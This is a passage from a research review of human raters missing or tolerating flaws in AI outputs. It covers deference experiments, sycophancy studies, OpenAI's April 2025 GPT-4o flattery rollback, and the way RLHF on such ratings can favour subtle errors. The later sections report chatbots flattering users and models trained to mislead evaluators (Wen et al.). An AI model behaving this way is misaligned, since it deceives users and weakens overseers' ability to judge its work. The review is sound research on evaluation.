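The second study gave people much more opportunity to find the AI's mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the list included the two Lojban verbs on which the choice depended.

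People got 74% of the questions right without the list and 73% with it. The list made no significant difference on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Recchia and colleagues chart accuracy on those questions without stating the figures, but overall accuracy limits what they can be. If people without the list accepted nine out of ten correct answers, they must have rejected only about a quarter of the wrong ones.

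People who had the list of suggested questions moved less towards GPT-4's answer than the others did when it was right, and just as far when it was wrong. The list therefore seems to have made people slightly more doubtful only of correct answers. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be helpful, so a better list might have helped more.

In both groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many correct statements, and a participant who confirms some of them may feel reassured about the rest. Someone could use the screen recordings to check how often this happened.

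Most participants seem to have believed GPT-4, and reluctance to penalise is unlikely to explain these results. Choosing the other answer offended nobody and needed no more justification than agreeing with GPT-4, and 39 of the participants could earn an extra $15 for each question they got right. Participants also became more confident in the wrong answers, which they would have had no reason to do if they had noticed the errors and kept quiet.

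Another ten people answered the questions using only online research, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 50% and 58%. Two others scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had read GPT-4's answers first, so people could find the evidence for most of the questions online.

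## Experiments that keep the flaw the same and change the reasons to object

Recchia and colleagues' participants had every reason to overrule GPT-4 when they thought it was wrong. Other experiments show everyone the same flawed work and vary the reasons to object, such as who supposedly produced it, who asks for the verdict or how often flaws turn up. The flaw is equally visible in every group, but varying these reasons can also affect how hard people look, as bonuses for finding errors can. A difference in verdicts is therefore good evidence about willingness to penalise only if people had already finished looking, or if looking took almost no effort.

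### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the flaw very easy to find. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. About half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the rest read that an AI grading system had. Each teacher then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

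A teacher who left the 5 alone would be 3 points away from the fair grade. These are the average distances:

| | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed grade too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Proposed grade too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought the grade came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error that remained when the grade was attributed to a colleague. The unadjusted difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%.

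When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But a combined analysis found a significant difference between the two cases.

The AI label accounts for only a small part of the problem. Teachers left nearly half of the 3-point error in place when a colleague had supposedly made it, and they left more of the lenient error than of the harsh one. Goulas and colleagues write that scepticism about lenient AI grades led teachers to "fully close the gap". This must mean the gap between the two labels, because the teachers' own grades were still 1.8 points away from the fair grade on average.

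The results fit both explanations: the teachers may have missed the error, or seen it and let it stand. A teacher may have counted four correct answers and still deferred to the proposed 5, or may have trusted the 5 and not counted. Since finding the error only required counting the correct answers, the teachers may well have noticed it. Goulas and colleagues lean towards this reading in their discussion of the study's limits, where they describe the effect as reluctance to override the AI. Elsewhere, though, they write of experts who "miss visible grading errors", which implies that the teachers didn't notice. Nobody asked the teachers whether the proposed grade was wrong, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

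### Does harshness make an AI look competent?

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers deferred to a harsh AI because its harshness made it look competent. After giving their own grade, teachers rated the grader on several qualities. The researchers attribute about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The figures add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each quality separately and the two overlap.

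This explanation conflicts with another finding from Goulas and colleagues, that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the grade was harsh. The 73% comes from multiplying the label's effect on perceived ability by the effect of perceived ability on the remaining error, and the explanation requires both effects to be positive. If the first is negative, the product can be positive only if teachers who thought more highly of the grader corrected more of its error, which is the opposite of deference. The AI's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller for harsh grades than for lenient ones, which might help explain why the two cases differ, but not why teachers followed the AI more than the colleague.

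Teachers also gave their opinion of the grader after deciding whether to let a 5 stand. Those who had let it stand had a reason to call the grader able, so their opinion may have resulted from their decision rather than caused it. Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The label effect is more secure because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

### Being polite to a computer

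People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people treat computers the same way. Participants worked through a session with a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on another identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it higher ratings, and their ratings varied less. A second study with talking computers had the same result.

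This design largely avoids the problem of effort. The groups differed only in how they answered the questions after the session, so people who gave kinder ratings to the computer that was asking can't have done so because they had watched it less closely. But the researchers had not planted a flaw, so the higher ratings show general generosity, which may or may not extend to a false claim that the rater has spotted.

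The effect also may not be real, or may no longer occur. Each of the two studies had only 30 participants, split into three groups. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text-based version with 132 people, but left out the paper questionnaire. The computer taught participants facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. In the original study, the average rating was 5.6 when participants gave it on the same computer and 4.5 when they used the other one. In the repeat, it was 5.7 on both.

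Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to technology that is new to them, and also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected and so were polite on both computers. The simplest explanation is that the original studies were too small to give a reliable estimate.

Studies of other devices give the effect little support. A replication record for Nass and colleagues' experiment lists one further attempt, made with robots in 2020, which did not find the effect. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people tried out handheld computers and smartphones and listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. The best support comes from *Media Equation Revisited* (Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues, 2009), which used an animated conversational character called Max. People rated Max's competence more highly when Max asked the questions than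 when they filled in a paper questionnaire in the same room, but their ratings of three other qualities did not differ significantly.

Whether people are polite to today's chatbots is an open question. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that they are, because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer does. If so, politeness would mainly affect the ratings that users give inside a conversation, because paid annotators usually score answers on a separate page, where the chatbot isn't asking for the rating.

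### Praise for a robot that is doing badly

People who train a machine by rewarding it may have another reason to be lenient. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had untrained people teach a simulated robot a task by sending it positive and negative rewards. Thomaz and Breazeal report in a longer account of this research, *Teachable robots* (2008), that about 70% of the rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly.

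Thomaz and colleagues found that people also used rewards to guide the robot towards what it should do next. Others may have praised the robot to encourage it, as they would a child. Someone who rewards the robot for either reason may know that its last move was a mistake. Developers who treat every reward as a judgement of the last move would then record that mistake as a success, even though the person noticed it and did not think it acceptable.

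Other cases are harder to interpret. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes an experiment by Knox and Stone in which people judged a program as it learned to play Tetris. 17% of them kept praising the program even though it played terribly. They may have been encouraging it or simply bad at judging Tetris.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) comes closer to keeping the flaw the same. People watched a virtual dog walk across a grid of tiles and used a slider to praise or criticise each step. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly for one group, passably for another and well for a third. People then tended to praise a step if the dog had behaved badly, and to criticise the same step if it had behaved passably or well.

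The step was equally visible to everyone, so this looks like a change in the standard people applied. They seem to have judged the dog by whether it was improving. A chatbot rater could similarly give a mediocre answer a good score because the last five were worse. But people may also have differed in what they noticed, because those who had watched the dog walk well had seen a better route and could recognise a poor one more easily.

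Neither encouragement nor grading on improvement requires the rater to enjoy the flaw, as users do when they prefer flattering answers.

### Supervisors who pass trainees they would rather fail

The clearest accounts of people who notice a flaw and don't penalise it come from medical training, where researchers call the problem "failure to fail". Dudek, Marks and Regehr (2005), in *Failure to Fail*, interviewed 21 clinical supervisors at the University of Ottawa about trainees whose work they had judged unsatisfactory. The supervisors gave four main reasons for not reporting poor performance:

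- They had not kept enough records during the placement to support a fail.
- They didn't know what they were supposed to record.
- They expected the trainee to appeal.
- There was little help to offer a trainee who failed.

These interviews rely on the supervisors' own accounts rather than an experiment, and blaming the paperwork is more comfortable than admitting to having missed the problem. The interviews also can't show how many weak trainees the supervisors never recognised. Some supervisors may have been unsure that a trainee was weak, as well as reluctant to fail them. *Failing Students* (Duffy, 2003) found that nursing mentors in Scotland often gave struggling students the benefit of the doubt early on, and then realised it was too late to start the formal process.

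Some of these reasons could affect people who are paid to rate AI outputs. If a platform demands a written explanation for every low mark, giving a 4 takes less work than giving a 2. Raters may also not know what to record, because they are sure that an answer is bad but can't say which rule it breaks. Clear guidelines would help with that, but they wouldn't stop a rater from giving a higher mark to avoid typing an explanation.

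Appeals are only partly relevant to rating AI outputs. A chatbot can't contest its grade, but a quality reviewer or the client can. A rater whose pay or future work depends on agreeing with other raters has a reason to avoid unusually low scores, even when those scores are right. This would make the rater reluctant to object to flaws that others tend to miss, but willing to object to obvious ones.

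The lack of help for failing trainees has no real counterpart in ordinary rating. A rater who rejects an answer doesn't have to arrange extra teaching or risk ending someone's career, and hasn't spent weeks working alongside the chatbot. But someone who supervises a coding agent and needs the code to work may have to wait for another attempt or write the code themselves if they reject it. That gives them a practical reason to accept a fault they consider tolerable.

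The medical interviews don't show how often AI raters hold back criticism. Rules on pay and written justifications vary between platforms, and none of the rating studies described so far randomly assigned people to an easy or a laborious way of giving a low score.

### Flaws that hardly ever turn up

Experience can also discourage people from objecting. The standard demonstration is the laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). People missed more targets when targets were rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

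*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reported follow-up experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, but also raised fewer false alarms. The paper found that rarity shifted people's criterion for reporting a target and did not reduce their sensitivity, meaning that rare targets were no harder to see.

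Part of this shift is sensible. Suppose that people began with a neutral criterion when half the images contained a target. A miss rate of 7% then implies a d′ of about 2.95. If d′ stayed the same when only 1% of images contained a target, the criterion with the fewest errors overall would be

c = ln(99 ÷ 1) ÷ 2.95 ≈ 1.56

With that criterion, people would miss about 53% of targets. They actually missed 30%, which corresponds to a c of about 0.95. They had become more reluctant to report a target, but less than they should have if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. The same shift is dangerous in cancer screening or airport security, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

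People with a higher criterion here may be failing to notice the target, not seeing it and keeping quiet. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, separate how much evidence people want before they call something a target from how long they search before giving up. The rarity of targets affects both, and someone who gives up early may never look at the target.

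Haste can also contribute to misses. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses for rare targets disappeared. People had apparently noticed the target just after pressing the "no target" key, too late to report it unless they could correct their answer. A rater who can't change a submitted score may likewise notice a flaw too late to penalise it.

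Cancer screening shows the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

The effect also occurs with text, which matters here because reading an AI's answer is not much like searching a picture. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock gave people 300 emails to process, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. An attack was most likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

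The evidence is thinner for AI errors. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, testers became less likely to refuse the dangerous command the more harmless requests they had already seen, which is consistent with the prevalence effect. But they may also have been getting tired or bored, and no group saw dangerous commands often. Schlicker and colleagues made the AI's errors more common as their session went on, but participants also had more practice by then, and the cases were different. Neither experiment showed people the same AI error in both a mostly sound batch and a mostly flawed one, so neither measures how many more errors raters miss because errors are rare.

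## Flattery as a flaw that people can recognise and still reward

People don't want malicious emails, so those who let one through have usually failed to recognise it. It is harder to tell why raters reward flattery, because they may recognise it and choose to reward it anyway.

Sycophancy means putting flattery or agreement ahead of accuracy or good advice. Suppose a user describes a quarrel in which they behaved badly, the chatbot replies that they did nothing wrong, and the user gives the reply 5 out of 5. The user may believe the reply, and so fail to notice the flaw. Or they may realise that the chatbot is just being agreeable and give the 5 anyway, either because they think this hardly matters or because the reply was nice to hear.

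To notice sycophancy, a person must believe both that the chatbot is taking the user's side and that it shouldn't be. People can see the agreement in the text, but often can't tell whether the user deserves it. Most studies of sycophancy measure whether people see the agreement, and few measure whether they think it is unwarranted.

### What readers see when researchers ask about flattery

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is. In the main experiment, 291 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot about a personal or moral problem. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user's view. Participants then said how far they agreed with statements about the chatbot, such as "Showed excessive flattery."

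On the final eight-item scale, which runs from 1 to 5, the flattering chatbots scored 4.09 on average and the challenging ones 2.70. This gap is very large, at 2.32 standard deviations. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, you could correctly guess the kind of chatbot from a single reader's score about 88% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new readers and different conversations, the gap was 1.57 standard deviations, and the guess would be right about 78% of the time.

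Part of the gap arises because the challenging chatbots disagreed openly, which is easy to see. The gap would probably have been smaller if the comparison had been with chatbots that took no side. But readers also scored the flattering chatbots much higher on the items about flattery and eagerness to please, so they weren't only noticing disagreement.

The scale measures three traits: uncritical agreement (supporting A's views without questioning them), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation). The table gives the correlation between readers' ratings of each trait and their other ratings of the chatbot, first for the original experiment and then for the repeat.

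| Trait that readers saw | Trust | Liking | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.05 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.20, −0.27 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Sycophancy overall | −0.08, −0.11 | −0.02, −0.05 | −0.11, −0.11 |

Readers who thought a chatbot was grovelling trusted it less, liked it less and rated its information lower. They seem to have penalised a flaw they noticed, though some may have distrusted the chatbot for another reason and then read its friendliness as grovelling. The correlations are also modest, since a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ratings.

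Readers saw far more uncritical agreement in the flattering chatbots, but the amount they saw had almost no connection with trust, liking or perceived quality. They rated whether B supported A's viewpoint, not whether B was wrong to do so, so this result doesn't show that they recognised a flaw and let it pass. Many may have thought that A deserved the support.

### Users who did not see it in their own conversations

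The readers were bystanders, but Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied people who were relying on the chatbot themselves. They gave 24 undergraduates, all novices at machine learning, two faulty programs to debug, each with four planted errors. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The researchers didn't tell the students that the chatbots differed.

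Students achieved about 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and about 5% with the sycophantic one. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem that didn't exist. The chatbot confirmed the problem and provided irrelevant code, which the student spent several more turns trying to get to run.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed differences between the chatbots. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot just validating their ideas. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed none. Students' ratings of how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the chatbots were did not differ significantly between the two, although 24 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. They did say that the correcting chatbot had offered more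 alternative ideas and that the program had improved more with it.

Some students blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's shortcomings. One thought it had done worse because their own questions were uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Many of the same students had noticed chatbots in everyday life contradicting themselves to agree with users, but they didn't recognise the sycophancy in this one.

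### Why a direct question makes such a difference

The readers in Rehani et al. only had to judge whether a description fitted, whereas the students in Bo et al. had to think of the description themselves after concentrating on something else for about an hour. A specific prompt made a similar difference for the scientists in Martin-Boyle et al. and the doctors in Schlicker et al.

The direct question may have suggested an answer to readers, but that should have raised the scores of flattering and challenging chatbots alike, so it can't easily explain a gap of more than two standard deviations between them.

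The two studies also differ in other ways. Bystanders have no stake in the praise, and the students' chatbots differed mainly in whether they endorsed technical mistakes, which a novice can't recognise. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. In its three-week experiment, participants discussed their own lives with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. At the end, they rated how much it had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched the researchers' instructions to the chatbots. So people can recognise agreement in their own conversations too, at least when asked after 12 sessions.

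The direct question therefore probably explains much of the difference in whether people report agreement, though the novices wouldn't have learned from it which of their ideas were wrong. Like the students, a rater who gives an overall score hasn't been asked about flattery.

### Higher marks for taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether sycophancy lowers ratings. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone who had described a dispute on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either sided with that person or agreed with the other users. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

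In both experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher on average. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), adds a third experiment and reports quality ratings 9% to 15% higher for sycophantic replies.

The imagined disputes are better evidence than the live conversations that people reward a flaw. In the live conversations, the researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Users who had behaved well were right to rate that chatbot lower. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so the 9% could also reflect a dislike of condemnation as much as a liking for flattery.

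Most of the people who gave the higher marks don't seem to have noticed the flaw. After reading a sycophantic reply to an imagined dispute, people rated the behaviour in question about 2 points more "right" on a seven-point scale than people who read the critical reply. They had apparently been persuaded, so they had no reason to mark the reply down. Participants also described the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as objective about equally often. Rathje and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that people thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and disagreeable ones were highly biased.

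People may also penalise candour more than they reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. It also scored lower for satisfaction than the other three. But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable.

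In a separate automated test, a simulated user kept pushing the model towards wrong answers. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. Naveed and Fain point out that these results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because participants never saw that test and were discussing matters of opinion. The instructions changed both the model's manner and the views it expressed, so people may have disliked how it disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself.

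### Choosing the sycophantic chatbot after trying the others

In all but one of these experiments, each participant used and rated only one chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues let people compare chatbots in another experiment from the same research as the three-week study. The 500 participants each described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had three short exchanges with each of three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned their reasoning. All three had the same instructions on tone.

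When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than people who chose the challenging chatbot to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

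The evidence is mixed on whether people think sycophantic advice is better. In a separate experiment, 391 people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but not for practical information. Over the three weeks of the longer experiment, people found their conversations with the sycophantic chatbot more helpful.

These results suggest that people reward sycophancy partly for reasons other than the quality of the advice, but they don't show that the 54.6% recognised it as flattery. Successful flattery makes people feel understood, and someone who thinks "this chatbot understands me" has probably not concluded that it would have sided with anybody. The researchers also asked which chatbot people wanted to keep talking to, rather than which had answered best, and wanting comfort is a reasonable basis for that choice. Asking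 "Which of these would have agreed with you whatever you had said?" would have shown how many people recognised the flattery.

### Warning users about flattery

If people reward sycophancy because they haven't noticed it, telling them about it should lower their ratings. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong. Others saw a longer version, which added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

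Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Only the longer warning significantly lowered ratings of the quality of its replies, by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither warning made people feel less understood.

Those effects are small, but so is the advantage they had to offset. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, sycophancy raised quality ratings by 0.46 points out of 7, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, as estimated from the reported margin of error. The longer warning may therefore have removed about two-fifths of the advantage. This is a rough comparison between two experiments, and the sycophantic chatbot was rated against one that condemned the user.

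The rest of the advantage could mean that people knew about the flattery and didn't mind, or that they accepted that the chatbot flatters people in general but not that it was flattering *them*. The warnings didn't significantly change how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. Someone who had concluded that the chatbot was wrong to take their side should have become less sure, so many people probably never applied the warning to their own case. However, Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research in which flattery from other people still influenced those who knew it was insincere. To settle the question, the researchers would have to point to a particular sentence in the reply and ask whether the user thought it was true.

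### People who notice and object, and people who notice and approve

Some users recognise sycophancy without help. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Some users recognised sycophancy from stock phrases of praise. Others ran their own tests, such as proposing a deliberately bad business plan, pretending to be somebody else, or putting the same question to a rival chatbot.

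Many users who noticed the flattery complained, wrote standing instructions telling the chatbot to challenge them, or moved to a competitor. One of them had no objection to the flattery until they recognised it. ChatGPT's praise had convinced this user that a project would succeed, and they abandoned the project after learning that the praise meant little.

Other users noticed the flattery and did not mind it. One had learned to skip the compliments and read only the useful part of each answer. As a rater, that user might notice the flattery every time and still not lower an answer's rating for it. Some users who were coping with trauma or loneliness valued the affirmation, and a few compared it to the unconditional acceptance that some therapists offer. They noticed the agreeableness but did not consider it a flaw. Whether any high ratings they gave would be mistaken depends on how the rating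 standard treats comfort.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 10% expressed positive ones. They got these figures by counting words from lists, and people who post about sycophancy have usually noticed it already, so the figures show that both reactions exist but not how common either is among ordinary users or paid raters.

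### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of rewarded flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

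Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users had tried the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

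OpenAI describes the decision to release the update as a choice between good results and the testers' subjective doubts. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and now says it was wrong to do so.

The testers noticed a change in GPT-4o's tone, but their unease was too vague to count as noticing sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, but apparently nobody connected it with the testers' unease. OpenAI as a whole therefore failed to notice the specific flaw and also gave little weight to the warning it did have.

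Even less is known about what the test users noticed, because OpenAI judged their reactions from combined figures, which can hide people who noticed the flattery and objected. If 60% of users had liked the new version and 40% had voted against it because they found it fawning, the new version would still have won, and the totals would not have shown why the 40% voted against it.

After the release, OpenAI monitored usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, which should help it notice the flaw. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user data look good, which should make it more willing to act on what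 its testers notice.

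## What each failure does to a model trained on ratings

A reward model learns to give flawed answers high scores if raters keep choosing them, whether the raters missed the flaw or noticed it without penalising it. The trained model may still behave differently depending on which happened.

### The same votes from different raters

Suppose many raters choose between two answers that are identical except that one has a flaw. Forty percent of the raters notice the flaw and always reject the flawed answer. The other 60% miss it and choose at random, so the flawed answer gets half of their votes, or 30% of the total.

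Reward models usually turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

which means that the reward gap between two answers is the natural logarithm of A's votes divided by B's. Here, the sound answer's reward is higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85.

The gap would also be 0.85 if every rater noticed the flaw but penalised it mildly, each picking the flawed answer 30% of the time. It would be the same if every rater noticed the flaw, but 40% always rejected the flawed answer and the other 60% didn't mind the flaw and chose at random.

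More votes would not help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. They don't reveal whether raters are split into camps, are individually inconsistent, or have no preference and are choosing because they have to. Saravanan and colleagues show that two additions fill in the missing information: asking the same rater again, and letting raters decline to choose. In the example, the results would be as follows, if raters judge afresh the second time and those who choose at random would rather not choose:

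| | Flawed answer wins | Same rater chooses differently the second time | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% notice and reject, 60% miss the flaw | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| All notice and penalise mildly | 30% | 42% | 0% |
| All notice, 40% reject, 60% don't mind | 30% | 30% | 60% |

The additions identify the raters who all penalise the flaw mildly. But they can't distinguish raters who missed the flaw from raters who noticed it and didn't mind, because neither group has a preference. Telling these two groups apart requires asking raters whether the answer contains an error.

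### When the flawed answer wins

A reward gap of 0.85 can be enough to nearly eliminate the flaw, even though most raters missed it. Developers usually train a model to earn high rewards without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. If β is 5, a model that gave the flawed answer half the time before training gives it about 1.4% of the time afterwards.

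Real answers differ in other ways too, though. Suppose only 20% of raters notice the flaw, and all of them reject the flawed answer. The other 80% prefer its style and choose it 70% of the time. The flawed answer then wins 56% of the votes. This gives it a reward advantage of 0.24, so the trained model gives that answer 77% of the time with β at 5, and 92% of the time with β at 10.

The sound answer would win only if at least 29% of raters noticed the flaw, because those who notice it already penalise it as heavily as they can.

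### Why missed flaws should become harder to see

The discussion so far has assumed that the flaw stays the same. A model in training can produce many versions of the same mistake, and the two failures should then have different effects on the model.

Say that a model gives a sound answer a third of the time, an answer with a crude error a third of the time, and an answer with a subtle error the rest of the time. 40% of raters notice the crude error and 5% notice the subtle one. As before, those who notice an error always reject the answer, and the others choose at random. Against the sound answer, the crude error wins 30% of votes and the subtle one wins 47.5%. With β at 5, training changes the mix like this:

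| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 33% | 62% |
| Subtle error | 33% | 37% |
| Crude error | 33% | 1% |

The model makes far fewer errors than before, but almost all the remaining errors are ones that only one rater in 20 notices. Someone who checks the new model by eye will overestimate how much it has improved.

Now suppose all the raters notice both errors and are equally forgiving of them. Both errors earn the same reward, so training favours neither the subtle one nor the obvious one. It instead favours the kinds of flaw people mind least, such as padding or mild flattery, and these remain easy to notice.

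*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, argues that when raters miss flaws, training discourages every misrepresentation they catch and reinforces every one they don't, until accidental errors have turned into sophisticated deception. This is an argument, not an empirical finding. It doesn't require the model to intend any of this, only that the model can produce errors of varying subtlety and that raters keep missing the subtle ones.

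If the argument is right, people who look hard for errors should find fewer in a model's outputs after it has been trained on ratings that miss errors.

### Evaluators with three minutes, or ten

Wen and colleagues tested something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks and had people judge 250 outputs per task from before and after training.

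In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Nobody told the evaluators which model they were judging.

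The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model based on Arena votes and once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments.

| | Reading, Arena votes | Reading, judged arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

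Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the later model failing on harder questions.

The evaluators had little reason to be lenient. They were judging whether the output was correct, not how much they liked it, and in the reading task they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They also didn't check less. They used the full three minutes for both reading models, spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

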